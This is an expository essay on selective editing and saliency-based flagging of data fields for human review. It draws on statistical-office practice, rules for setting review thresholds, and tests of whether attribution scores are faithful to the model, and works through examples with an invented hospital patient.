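National statistical offices arrived at the same structure without gradients. Their staff used to check survey returns record by record, which was slow and expensive. De Waal (2013), in *Selective Editing*, describes an alternative based on the "rather shocking" idea that an office does not have to find and correct every error. The office scores each answer by how much an error in it might distort the published figures, combines these item scores into a record score, and has staff review the records that score highest.

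The clearest version of the item score comes from Statistics Spain. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, define it for a numerical answer from respondent $k$ as

$$s_k=d_k\cdot P(\delta_k=1\mid Z)\cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|e_k|\;\big|\;\delta_k=1,Z\bigr]$$

where $\delta_k$ equals 1 if the answer is wrong, $e_k$ is the size of the error, and $Z$ is everything else the office knows about the respondent. The design weight $d_k$ is roughly the number of people or firms that the respondent represents. The office estimates a total by multiplying each answer by its weight and adding up the results, so the derivative of the total with respect to one answer is simply $d_k$. The Spanish score is therefore the expected-change formula with a published total in place of the risk model. Since a total is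 linear, no approximation is involved.

Not every office includes suspicion as a separate factor. In *Selective Editing in Python*, a software guide from the UK's Office for National Statistics, the score is the design weight times the gap between the reported and predicted values, as a percentage of the previous period's total. One respondent in the guide's example has a weight of 20 and reports 800 where the prediction is 424. The previous total was 800,000, so the score is 0.94, high enough for staff to follow up. But a firm that really had grown that much would get the same score. Di Zio and Guarnera (2013), in *A Contamination Model for Selective Editing*, warn that scores without a suspicion term produce a large share of false alarms.

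Di Zio and Guarnera, who work at Italy's statistical office, estimate suspicion from the recorded values themselves. They assume that true values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that a proportion $\pi$ of entries contain an added error, which makes the variance of those entries $\alpha$ times as large. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a recorded value $y$ is wrong:

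$$\tau(y)=\frac{\pi\,N(y;\mu,\alpha\sigma^2)}{(1-\pi)\,N(y;\mu,\sigma^2)+\pi\,N(y;\mu,\alpha\sigma^2)}$$

Suppose that heart rates on the ward average 85 with a standard deviation of 18, that 2% of entries are wrong, and that $\alpha$ is 10. The suspicion is then below 1% for a recorded heart rate of 90, about 10% for 130, and above 99.9% for 190. If the 190 is wrong, the expected true value is 95.5, and replacing 190 with that value lowers the risk model's predicted probability by 0.27. With a flat error rate of 2%, the score would reflect almost none of that change. However, the near-certainty that 190 is wrong is misleading, because some patients with abnormal heart rhythms do reach 190, and a normal distribution gives such values almost no probability.

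The US Census Bureau tried a simpler measure on export records. García and Bartha (2012), in *Score Functions for Selective Editing of the US Census Bureau Trade Data*, measured suspicion by how far a shipment's unit price lay from the median for that commodity, relative to the usual spread of prices. They multiplied this by how much the commodity's total would change if the shipment had sold at the median price. Correcting the highest-scoring 14% of records for stainless steel scrap, and 36% for brown rice, brought each estimate close to the final published total. Statistics Sweden also prefers a graded measure of suspicion to pass-or-fail rules. Norberg (2016), in *SELEKT*, reports that the office had introduced its software for this in eleven surveys.

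An office usually calculates a record score by adding up the item scores or taking the largest. The invented patient's four expected changes add up to 0.020, and the largest is 0.013. A record with ten fields at 0.003 each would rank above hers by sum (0.030) but below hers by maximum. The sum suits a reviewer who will go through the whole file, and the maximum is better for one who has time for only a single check.

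### Two Spanish tests of learned suspicion

An office that keeps both the original answers and the corrected ones can train a model to predict errors. Barragán and colleagues did this for the "social class" variable in Spain's part of the European Health Interview Survey, which the office derives from each respondent's occupation code. An error in a categorical variable has no size, so the item score is the design weight times the chance of error. A random forest estimated that chance from age, sex, education, job situation and similar answers, and the office retrained it as staff finished each batch of reviews. Staff systematically reviewed the first 5,000 or so questionnaires, and the half with the highest scores contained about 75% of the erroneous ones, compared with about 50% expected in a random half. The gain is useful, but staff who reviewed only the higher-scoring half would still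 miss about a quarter of the erroneous questionnaires.

*A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data* (Forteza and García-Uribe, 2025) describes a model that predicts which households in the Banco de España's survey of household finances will be phoned again after their interview. Editors read every completed interview, and if they suspect a serious error or omission that they cannot resolve from the file, the survey company calls the household back. This happened to about one household in six in the 2017 and 2020 surveys. The model uses about 275 variables, including the household's answers, the time spent on each section, the interviewer's experience and typed comments, and dozens of automatic consistency checks.

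Gradient-boosted trees performed best of the five methods. Given one household that needed a call and one that did not, they ranked the pair correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 2022 survey, which was not used in training, they did so 73% of the time, and ordinary logistic regression came within a percentage point of that. At one of the cut-offs considered, staff would review 40% of interviews and catch 71% of those that needed a call.

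This score combines how likely an error is with how serious it is, and Forteza and García-Uribe say they cannot separate the two without a predicted value for each answer. They also did not test whether using the score would change the survey's estimates. The labels are another problem, because a model trained on past reviews learns the reviewers' habits along with the respondents' mistakes. Differences between reviewers explained about 16% of the variation in the model's prediction errors, which suggests that whether a household got a call depended partly on who read the file.

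Forteza and García-Uribe suggest that a report of Shapley values for each case might guide reviewers, but leave it to the editing team to find out whether it would help. One difficulty is that the most influential variable in their results, the number of days since fieldwork began, helps to rank households but is not something a reviewer can correct. It was influential because early interviews needed more calls.

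### Totals and individuals

These offices need accurate published totals, whereas a nurse or caseworker has to protect each person. In a total, one firm's overstatement can cancel another's understatement, and a small firm's mistake has little effect. García and Bartha cite a 1997 study by Lindell in which the 20% of erroneous records that ranked highest accounted for 90% of the total correction. Such concentration is typical of business data, where a few large firms can dominate a total, so case reviewers should not expect the same result. De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus (2011) note in *The editing of statistical data* that selective editing is less useful for surveys of people, because individuals have similar influence on the results.

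In case review every person counts once, so the gradient of that person's own score replaces the design weight. A statistical office can accept small errors in most of its records and still publish a good estimate, but if a caseworker skips a file with a wrong rent figure, that household gets the wrong benefit, however accurate the state's average is.

### Where estimates of suspicion come from

The easiest way to judge whether a value is likely to be wrong is to check it against rules. De Waal and colleagues distinguish hard rules, which every valid record must satisfy, from soft rules, which pick out unlikely values. A hard rule might require total costs to equal the sum of their parts, and a soft rule might flag a firm whose turnover per employee has risen more than tenfold in a year. The household finance survey has checks for rent income greater than the value of the property and for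 food spending above total spending. On a ward, an upper limit on creatinine in mg/dL would catch a reading of 2.0 mg/dL entered as 177, its value in micromoles per litre.

A broken rule often does not show which field is wrong. If profit does not equal turnover minus costs, the mistake could be in any of the three. The usual automatic method changes as few fields as possible to make the record satisfy every rule, and it can give extra protection to fields that are normally reliable. Similarly, when a unit price in US trade data looks wrong, analysts tend to change the quantity rather than the shipment's value. For a human reviewer, a broken rule makes several fields more suspect, and the gradient can help to decide which to check first.

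Rules can also check a value when there is nothing to compare it with. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* tests this on crystal measurements that software had extracted from published papers. Of 112 values that had already passed the software's own checks, 30 were defective, and further checks that needed no reference data, mainly rules about crystal symmetry, caught 21 of them. Few fields in a benefit application obey laws as strict as those of crystals, so rules will probably catch a smaller share of the errors there.

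Past corrections can show which fields and which sources tend to be wrong. *Guided Data Repair* (Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues) gives an example in which customer addresses from one data-entry source usually have the wrong city but the right postcode. A single error rate for the city field would be too low for that source and too high for the others. However, corrections are a biased sample if staff check only flagged records, because errors in other records never enter the training data. Also checking a small random sample of unflagged records would reduce this bias.

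Disagreement between two sources is another sign of error. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) fills in a 133-column table from reports of prostate cancer trials. One AI agent reads the whole report, including page images, while another searches the text for relevant pages. The system sends a human reviewer the cells where the two disagree and those with values that a separate check could not confirm. These cells made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors, and 27% of them were wrong. Correcting every error in them would raise accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% for reviewing the same number of cells at random.

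These figures imply that about 7% of the cells outside the queue were also wrong, so a designer could set the chance of error at 0.27 for queued cells and 0.07 for the rest. The errors outside the queue, 60% of the total, include those where both agents made the same mistake. On a ward, disagreement between a nurse's entry and a monitor's reading could help identify likely errors in the same way, unless the nurse had copied the number from the monitor.

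Software can also predict each field from the rest of the record and treat a value as suspicious if it is far from the prediction. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* points out that this method cannot tell an error from a real anomaly. That is a serious limitation in medicine, because patients with unusual readings are often the sickest.

### What a check is worth

Expected change treats a fall in risk from 0.97 to 0.84 as equal to a fall from 0.71 to 0.58, although with a decision threshold of 0.65 only the fall to 0.58 would cancel an alert. Value-of-information methods take the decision into account. The value of checking a field is the expected loss from deciding now, minus the expected loss from deciding after the check. If a ward alerts at a threshold $t$, it is implicitly indifferent between alerting and waiting at that level of risk. The loss from alerting for a patient whose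 correct risk is lower can then be taken as proportional to the distance below $t$. For a patient who currently triggers an alert, this gives

$$\text{VOI}_j=\sum_v P(v\mid\text{record})\,\max\bigl(0,\;t-f(x_{j\to v})\bigr)$$

If errors are equally likely in either direction, there is a 5% chance that the invented patient had no prior admissions, which would put her risk at 0.525, so checking that field is worth 0.0063. Checking her heart rate is worth 0.0022. Prior admissions still ranks first, but a call to another hospital might take fifteen minutes, while a nurse can recount a pulse in one. Checking the heart rate is therefore worth about five times as much per minute of staff time.

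If the same patient had three prior admissions, her risk would be 0.870, and no single correction of typical size would bring it below 0.65. Checking any field would then have a value of zero, although the expected change for prior admissions would still be 0.0068. A reviewer could move on to another case if only the alert mattered, but not if they were also responsible for keeping the record accurate.

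The loss can be defined without reference to a decision. Yakout and colleagues measure it by how far a database breaks its own consistency rules, and they rank groups of suggested corrections by how much they expect a user's answers to reduce it. Sintos, Agarwal and Yang (2019), in *Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking*, choose which numbers to verify, within a budget, to make the answer to a question as certain as possible. In one of their examples, three independent values are each 0 or 1, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of being 1, and the question is whether they add up to less than 3. The best value to check is the one with a chance of 1/4, even though the one with a chance of 1/2 is the most uncertain. A single 0 is enough to bring the sum below 3, and the value with a chance of 1/4 is the most likely to be 0.

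Sintos and colleagues also show that trying to make an answer more certain can mean checking different values than trying to overturn it. Similarly, a benefits agency that ranks fields by the chance that a correction would reduce a payment will find overpayments but leave underpayments in place, even though both count as errors.

Value of information requires more inputs than expected change does. A designer needs a distribution of possible true values for each field and a judgment of how bad each kind of wrong decision is. Checking one field at a time also misses errors that matter only in combination. If the patient with three prior admissions truly had a heart rate of 70 and a creatinine of 1.0, her risk would fall to 0.500 and the alert would be canceled. If the two errors were independent, the chance of both would be about 1 in 20,000. But the real chance could be much higher, because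 a nurse who entered another patient's results in her chart would make both values wrong at once.

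## Setting the threshold for a flag

Saliency scores rank the fields in a record, and the review threshold determines how many of them reviewers check. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 cases with 20 fields each, and 1% of the 20,000 entries are wrong, for a total of 200 errors. A threshold that flags 15% of the fields gives reviewers 3,000 entries to check. Flagging at random would catch about 30 of the errors. A method twice as good as chance would catch about 60 and miss the other 140.

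In that second case, flag precision (the share of flagged fields that are wrong) is 2%, and flag recall (the share of wrong fields that get a flag) is 30%. At five minutes per check, reviewing the 3,000 flagged fields takes 250 hours, or about four hours for each error found. The 17,000 fields without a flag still contain 140 errors, an error rate of 0.8%, which is only slightly lower than the 1% for all fields. To find 160 of the 200 errors with the same number of checks, the error rate among flagged fields would have to be more than five times the overall rate.

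Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. No threshold will fix scores that don't rank wrong entries ahead of correct ones. The choice of rule still affects how the checks are spread over cases and how much a designer has to know before setting the threshold.

### A fixed score

The simplest rule flags every field whose score exceeds a fixed cut-off. The invented patient's rescaled scores are 0.200 for heart rate, 0.173 for prior admissions, 0.160 for creatinine and 0.133 for age, so a cut-off of 0.15 flags the first three. A fixed cut-off makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for every field, case and version of the model.

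In her model, this cut-off mostly filters patients by predicted risk. Each score is a constant times $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the predicted risk $p$ is 0.5. The heart rate score can exceed 0.15 only when the predicted risk is between 0.21 and 0.79, and the age score never can, so the patients with the highest predicted risk would get no flags.

A fixed cut-off also fails when the model changes. Suppose retraining multiplies all the model's weights and its constant by 1.5. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the new version makes the same decision for every patient as the old one and ranks their fields in the same order. But the invented patient's four scores are now 0.259, 0.225, 0.207 and 0.173, so every field exceeds the cut-off of 0.15. Differentiating the logit instead of the probability also puts every field above 0.15, because her lowest score is then 0.60. Someone has to choose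 a new cut-off after every such change.

Normalising the scores within each record removes the dependence on overall scale, but which fields are flagged then depends on how the scores are normalised. Kim and colleagues suggested their cut-off of 0.8 for normalised gradients. If the software divides each of the invented patient's scores by the highest one, heart rate gets 1, prior admissions 0.87 and creatinine 0.80, so two fields exceed the cut-off and a third equals it. If the software divides by the sum of the scores, heart rate has the highest score at only 0.30, so no field reaches the cut-off.

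*IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) sets the cut-off 20% above the score each field would have if all were equally important. With four fields whose scores sum to one, the cut-off is 0.30. Heart rate matches this score but does not exceed it. The paper describes the 20% as adjustable and leaves the effect of changing it to future work.

### The top few fields

Another option is to flag the same number of fields in every case. For the invented patient, the top two are heart rate and prior admissions. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by the same factor, as in the retraining described above or a switch to the logit, doesn't change the flags. The rule also flags the heart rate mistyped as 190, which the fixed cut-off misses.

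Rescaling a single field can still change the order. Using the kidney clinic's standard deviation moves creatinine from third place to first. Retraining can also reorder the fields if it changes some weights more than others, although the number of flags stays the same.

Flagging two fields in every case makes staffing easy to plan, since 1,000 cases always require 2,000 checks. But some cases need more checking than others. If there are 200 errors in 1,000 cases, at least 800 cases contain no error, and each of them would still get two flags. A record that a clerk filled in with another person's details would also get only two. Reviewers who see flags on every case, nearly all of them on correct entries, have good reason to start ignoring them.

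### A percentile of past scores

A percentile rule flags a field if its score is higher than, for example, 85% of the scores from earlier cases. Some cases get more flags than others, but the total stays near 15% of fields as long as new cases resemble old ones. After a rescaling, the designer runs the new version on the old records to find the new cut-off, which selects the same fields as before. Keeping the old cut-off would bring back the problem of the fixed score.

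The designer can set one percentile threshold for the pooled scores of all fields or a separate one for each field. Pooling gives most of the flags to fields with generally steep gradients. Separate thresholds flag scores that are unusually high for their own field, and changing a field's units does not affect which scores are flagged. However, they flag age as often as prior admissions, even though age is much less likely to be wrong.

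*ADAG* (2026) compared a percentile rule with a top-scores rule for highlighting pieces of text. A language model then wrote descriptions based on the highlights. The descriptions were best when the threshold was the highest percentile that still highlighted at least one piece in each set. This is weak evidence about human reviewers because a language model read the highlights.

The US Census Bureau has tested percentile cut-offs across censuses five years apart. In its census of businesses, software corrects entries that fail automatic checks, and analysts review some of the affected records. Thompson and Hostetter, in *Investigation of Selective Editing Procedures Using Quinquennial Data*, scored each business by its largest automatic correction, multiplied by the business's survey weight. Businesses scoring above a "critical value" would go to an analyst. The Bureau needs that value before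 the new data arrive, so it has to calculate it from the previous census.

Thompson and Hostetter tried five percentiles of the 1992 scores as thresholds. For each one, they compared the share of businesses that analysts would review with the error that would remain in the published totals if the other businesses kept their reported values. Reviewing slightly fewer businesses can leave much more error. In construction, moving from the 75th to the 85th percentile cut the average share for review from 2% to 1%, but the average error in total annual payroll rose from 3% to 45%.

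Thompson and Hostetter then applied the 1992 cut-offs to data from 1997. Scores had shifted by a small but statistically significant amount in 27 of 41 industries, but most of the cut-offs still worked. They attribute this to the same kinds of error, mainly typing slips and totals that do not add up, recurring from one census to the next. For department stores, however, every cut-off sent more than 30% of businesses to analysts. The paper recommends a fallback plan for such industries and a second tier of flags. Analysts must review records above the chosen percentile, and they review those up to ten percentile points below it as time permits.

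A single cut-off can also leave too many errors in one group. The Bureau uses census records to design later surveys, and errors left in the records of small businesses exaggerated how much those businesses varied. With one cut-off per industry, the most precise survey design tested would have called for samples twice as large as necessary, on average, in the service industries. Separate cut-offs by business size reduced the excess to 1%. A hospital could set separate cut-offs for different wards, provided each has enough past cases. Thompson and Hostetter found that their method did not work for groups of fewer than 20 records. In García and Bartha's trade-data study, the useful stopping point differed between commodities, but there were too many to inspect one by one, so they also examined broader groups.

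### A statistical test against noise

A significance test seems to offer a less arbitrary cut-off, because it flags only gradients larger than chance would produce. Chance enters through the training data. The software can calculate a finished model's gradient exactly, but a model trained on a different sample might respond differently. A test can therefore help to remove flags that depend on the particular training sample.

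Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, average the squared gradient for a field over a dataset and test whether the true average is zero. In 250 simulated datasets with eight fields, one of them irrelevant to the outcome, the test detected all seven relevant fields every time. The irrelevant field also came out as significant in 35% of the datasets with one method of computing the cut-off, although the intended rate was 5%, and in none with a second method.

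Statistical significance makes a poor review threshold because, with enough data, a test can detect a response too small to matter to a reviewer, so nearly every field gets flagged. In a network trained on 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, only four of the 68 variables were insignificant. Even among the ten highest-scoring variables, the largest test statistic was 29 times the smallest.

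The test by Horel and Giesecke also applies to a variable across all records, whereas a flag concerns one entry. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, test the gradient for one field in one record. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They draw many sets of weights, compute the gradient with each, and check whether zero is plausible given the results. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the cosine of a field, and the cosine curve is flat at zero. The test correctly tended to find the field insignificant in records where its value was close to zero, although the field matters elsewhere.

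In another simulation, 50 of 100 fields were irrelevant. Liu and colleagues combined the results for individual records to decide whether each field was relevant. With 10,000 records, every decision was correct. With 1,000 records, 18% of the fields identified as significant by the gradient version were irrelevant, and it missed 16% of the relevant ones. The method also requires a Bayesian network, so a hospital could not add it directly to an ordinary model it already uses.

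Other methods use less computation to estimate what chance would produce. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) uses resampled data to estimate how large the gradients would be if a field had no association with the outcome. Horel and Giesecke add columns of random numbers to the training data to get an estimate of scale for their test. A designer could also add random columns and flag only the fields that score higher than those columns.

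Tests also exist for whole highlighted regions. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) tests whether the part of an image with saliency above a threshold differs from a reference. The test takes the threshold as given, so it cannot help to choose one. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) extends this kind of test to networks of connected items, but it assumes normally distributed noise in the inputs, which does not describe errors such as swapped digits or values in the wrong unit.

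None of these tests estimates the chance that an entry is wrong. A test on the gradient of the probability would probably miss the mistyped heart rate of 190, for example. Testing many fields also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a record with 20 irrelevant fields would get one flag on average.

### A cost rule

A cost rule flags a field when checking it costs less than the expected loss from leaving it alone. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the condition for a field that has probability $q$ of being correct. An error costs $L$, a check costs $c$, and the field has probability $r$ of being wrong after review. Accepting the field has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$, and reviewing it costs $c+rL$, so review is better when

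$$q<1-r-\frac{c}{L}$$

A check is worthwhile only if the suspicion exceeds $r+c/L$. If a check costs \$4, an error costs \$200 and 1% of reviewed fields are still wrong, staff should check any field with a suspicion above 3%. If an error costs \$50, the threshold rises to 9%. If an error costs \$4, no check is worthwhile. Lonkar concludes that one threshold is generally not optimal for fields whose errors have different consequences.

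A sensitivity score is not a probability, so if a designer replaced $1-q$ in the rule with a gradient, the cut-off could not be interpreted in terms of money or errors. The gradient can help to estimate $L$, because an error that barely changes the output will rarely change a decision, though it may still matter for other uses of the record.

Lonkar's condition also treats $r$ as fixed, but reviewers will probably leave fewer errors in fields that had fewer to begin with. If reviewers miss a fixed share $m$ of errors, the threshold for suspicion becomes $c/((1-m)L)$. If $m$ is 20%, a check costs \$4 and an error costs \$200, the threshold is 2.5%.

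Staff may not have time for every check that the rule justifies, so Lonkar adds a limit on the share of cases they can review or the hours they can spend on review. Lonkar argues that a system does not qualify for automatic processing if no threshold satisfies both this limit and the maximum acceptable error rate. The paper is theoretical and includes no test of the rule on real documents.

### Fields that could change the decision

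The last rule flags a field if a plausible error in it would move the case across the decision threshold. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the invented patient's logit has to fall by 0.7 to cancel the alert. Dividing 0.7 by each field's weight gives the change needed in that field, which the rule compares with the typical error used earlier to calculate the expected change in output.

| Field | Rescaled score | Above 0.15 | In the top two | Change that brings the risk to 0.5 | Typical error | Decision flips |
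|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.200 | Yes | Yes | 14 beats | 20 beats | Yes |
| Prior admissions | 0.173 | Yes | Yes | 1.2 admissions | 1 admission | No |
| Creatinine | 0.160 | Yes | No | 0.78 mg/dL | 1.0 mg/dL | Yes |
| Age | 0.133 | No | No | 17.5 years | 10 years | No |

This rule flags heart rate and creatinine. The top-two rule flags prior admissions, which cannot change the decision alone, and omits a field that can. If the patient had no prior admissions, her risk would be 0.525 and the alert would stand. Dividing the margin by the gradient works well here and gives 15 beats per minute for heart rate and 0.84 mg/dL for creatinine. For a more complex model, the software can instead rerun the record with each typical error in place, which is slower.

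The flags depend heavily on the margin between the score and the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, as in earlier examples, a change of two beats or 0.1 mg/dL would cancel the alert, and so would a typical error in any of the four fields. If the patient had three prior admissions and the threshold were 0.5, cancelling the alert would take an error of 38 beats or 2.1 mg/dL, and no field would be flagged. Reviewers would therefore mostly check borderline cases.

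Prior admissions is also the field most likely to be wrong, with a 10% chance of error, but this rule does not flag it. The chance of an error in the direction that could flip the decision is only about 1% for heart rate and about 0.5% for creatinine. A designer can bring the rule close to the value-of-information calculation by requiring a minimum chance of a flip before a field is flagged.

The size of a plausible error also has to depend on the recorded value. The heart rate mistyped as 9 cancels the alert, and restoring the alert takes a correction of 67 beats per minute, so a rule that allows for errors of only up to 20 would not flag the field. But a conscious patient cannot have a heart rate of 9, so the software should try normal heart rates instead.

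### Choosing the cut-off on past cases

All of these rules contain a number that someone has to choose, whether it is a score, a percentile or the size of a plausible error. Past cases with known corrections provide a way to choose it:

1. Collect cases in which staff checked every field, and keep the original entries alongside the corrections.
2. Run the current model on the original entries and compute the scores.
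3. For each possible cut-off, count the checks, the errors found and the decisions that the corrections would have changed.
4. Choose a cut-off that staff have time for, and fix it.
5. Apply it once to cases that played no part in the choice, preferably from a later period or another site.

Recall cannot be measured from records in which staff checked only the flagged fields. The number of known errors also limits the precision of the estimate. If a held-out set contains 100 errors and the flags catch 30, the true recall could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, and the range is wider if errors cluster in the same files. Showing that unflagged fields are nearly free of errors takes far more data. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent fields with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 are wrong.

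Designers can use the same cases to compare scoring methods, but should compare them at more than one threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on images of skin lesions and found that the choice of threshold alone could reverse their ranking. Aksoy recommends averaging performance over the full range of thresholds, but for a review team, the thresholds that produce a manageable number of flags matter most.

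Two studies from 2026 give evidence about how well cut-offs carry over to new cases. Both set thresholds on a model's confidence that its output is correct, not on gradients, so they do not show that gradient-based flags find errors.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much AI output a person must check, starting with the least confident items, to leave no more than 1% of items wrong in document tasks from financial services. An ideal threshold, chosen with knowledge of where the errors were, required checking 40.0% of the output from tools that cited sources and stated their confidence. A threshold chosen on half the cases and applied to the other half required checking 48.8%, and it still left more than 1% of items wrong in three of 20 configurations.

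The paper's headline figure is a larger gap of 2.7 times, but it comes from tools that stated no confidence. The hindsight calculation put their review burden at 37.5%, but in practice a reviewer had to check everything because there was no basis for skipping anything. For tools that also checked their own answers, the burden was lower in practice (43.5%) than in the hindsight calculation (47.0%). This was not an improvement, because the threshold left too many errors in four of 20 configurations.

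*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the government in Bangladesh uses to digitise land registers. A model drafts each record from a scanned page, and staff compare the draft with the scan. A page gets a quick check instead of a full review if the model's confidence is at least 0.99 for every field and no validation rule has raised a warning. On register index pages from 15 test villages, the confidence rule alone passed 52.8% of pages, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct.

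The designers had chosen 0.99 after seeing pages from some of the test villages, so Munim and colleagues also chose cut-offs using 14 other villages. The lowest cut-off that reached 99% accuracy there was 0.965. In the test villages it passed 70.2% of pages, but only 98.7% of those were correct. The lowest cut-off that meets a target in one sample may do so partly by chance, so accuracy is likely to be somewhat lower on new pages. A stricter method, which required a statistical upper bound on the error rate to stay within 1%, gave a cut-off of 0.989. This passed 54.5% of the test pages at 99.2% accuracy.

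Results varied between villages more than the averages show. With the 0.99 cut-off, the share of pages passed ranged from 16.7% to 87.6%, and accuracy was below 99% in five of the 15 villages. Raising the cut-off to 0.999 left one village below 99%, but only 12.6% of pages passed. Like a decision threshold, a review threshold may not suit a new site, so a hospital that adopts another hospital's threshold can expect similar variation. Munim and colleagues recommend starting each new village with a stricter cut-off and auditing the pages that get only a quick check.

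## Testing whether the scores describe the model

A reviewer who checks a flagged field assumes that the model responds strongly to it. Testing the scores' faithfulness to the model tests this assumption. The result doesn't depend on whether the recorded values are correct, so a team can run the test with only the model and some past records, before anyone has looked for errors.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness. One measures how far the prediction falls when someone removes the highest-scoring fields. Another checks for completeness, the adding-up property that integrated gradients have by design and sensitivity scores lack. Boggust and colleagues note that saliency methods often pass some tests and fail others, and they consider faithfulness too broad a goal. For a field flag, it is enough to test whether an error of realistic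 size in the field would move the output as far as the score implies.

### Rerunning the model with realistic changes

The most direct test is to change a field, run the model again and compare the actual change in the output with the change the gradient predicts. The earlier reruns with typical errors did this on a small scale. For the invented 70-year-old with a predicted risk of 0.668, the actual changes were within 6% of the predicted ones, so her scores pass, but the scores for the record with the heart rate mistyped as 190 fail.

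A team would repeat this on several hundred records and include extreme values, where gradients are least reliable. The altered records must also be possible. If the software lowers a patient's systolic blood pressure below the diastolic, the model's response shows little about how it treats real patients.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran a test of this kind on 32 datasets, using logistic regression and two kinds of tree model. They did not include gradients. They compared three methods that probe a model from outside:

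- Feature ablation replaces each field with its average and records the change in output.
- Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered records.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the record.

On a scale from −1 to 1, average faithfulness was between 0.79 and 0.99 for feature ablation, between 0.21 and 0.57 for Kernel SHAP, and between −0.10 and 0.50 for LIME, depending on the models' accuracy. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation did so well partly because the test alters fields in much the same way as the method does. This similarity matters because few recording errors replace a value with the average. If the alterations resembled real errors, feature ablation would measure exactly what a reviewer needs.

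*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested gradient-based methods on three artificial tables, each with 5,000 records and 20 fields, built so that only five or six fields affected the outcome. After training a neural network on each table, Katakam measured how much of each method's total attribution went to the irrelevant fields. For gradient times input, the share was 30%, 46% and 54% on the three tables. For a version of SHAP designed for neural networks, it was 16%, 41% and 50%. Katakam's method, which filters each gradient to keep patterns that recur across the training data, reduced the share to 7%, 24% and 40%.

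These figures may exaggerate the methods' mistakes. The correct answers come from the formulas that generated the data, but on the two harder tables the networks had fitted their training labels perfectly, including the random errors in them. A network that has memorised those errors may respond to irrelevant fields, and a faithful score would then show that response. The comparison also leaves out the plain gradient.

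Katakam then used two real tables, one of incomes and one of credit card defaults. For each method, Katakam replaced the highest-ranked fields with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. All five methods nearly tied. This test uses a method's average ranking over all records, so it cannot show which method would give the best flags for one patient.

Removal tests can also give inconsistent results. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, some methods do well when the test removes the most relevant inputs first but badly when it starts with the least relevant. Occlusion, which hides part of the input and reruns the model, generally does well, while integrated gradients and gradient times input often do badly.

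### Randomising the weights

A method that gives much the same scores whatever the model has learned is useless for checking that model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two simple tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

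Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change when the weights became random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the scores, but the ranking by absolute value stayed similar because the input values dominated the product. This matters because flags usually ignore the sign. If the invented model took its fields in their original units and had random weights, the patient's heart rate of 90 would almost always outrank her single prior admission, because the weight for prior admissions would have to be more than 90 times the weight for heart rate to reverse the order. Rescaled gradients have a similar problem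 in such a model, because heart rate has a standard deviation of 18 and prior admissions one of 1.3. A team should therefore run the test on a model with standardised inputs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images used. On tasks designed to remove this influence, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. Passing is weak evidence, because a program that produced new random scores each time would also pass. For tabular models, the test is mainly an easy way to find software faults, such as a flagging tool that still uses an old version of the model.

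### Adding noise and shifting the inputs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that nearly identical images can have very different explanations. They searched for changes that would disrupt the explanation, whereas ordinary measurement noise is random and usually disrupts it less.

Random noise can still change a flag. If a nurse counts the invented patient's heart rate as 94 instead of 90, the sensitivity score for creatinine falls from 0.160 to 0.148. With a review threshold of 0.15, the creatinine field loses its flag, although the order of the four fields stays the same. To measure this effect, a team can add realistic amounts of noise to past records and count how many flags appear or disappear. It should also check whether the model's response to each field has changed, because if that response is erratic, a faithful score has to change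 too.

Pereira and colleagues added small amounts of noise to their tabular records and measured how much the explanations changed. LIME was generally the most stable method and Kernel SHAP the least, though some of Kernel SHAP's instability may have come from using only 200 random samples per explanation. Feature ablation was usually stable. On a scale where 0 means no change, its averages for typical noise were all below 0.65, but its worst result was 72.6. LIME was also the least faithful of the three on average, so a team that chose a method only for its stability could end up with less faithful explanations.

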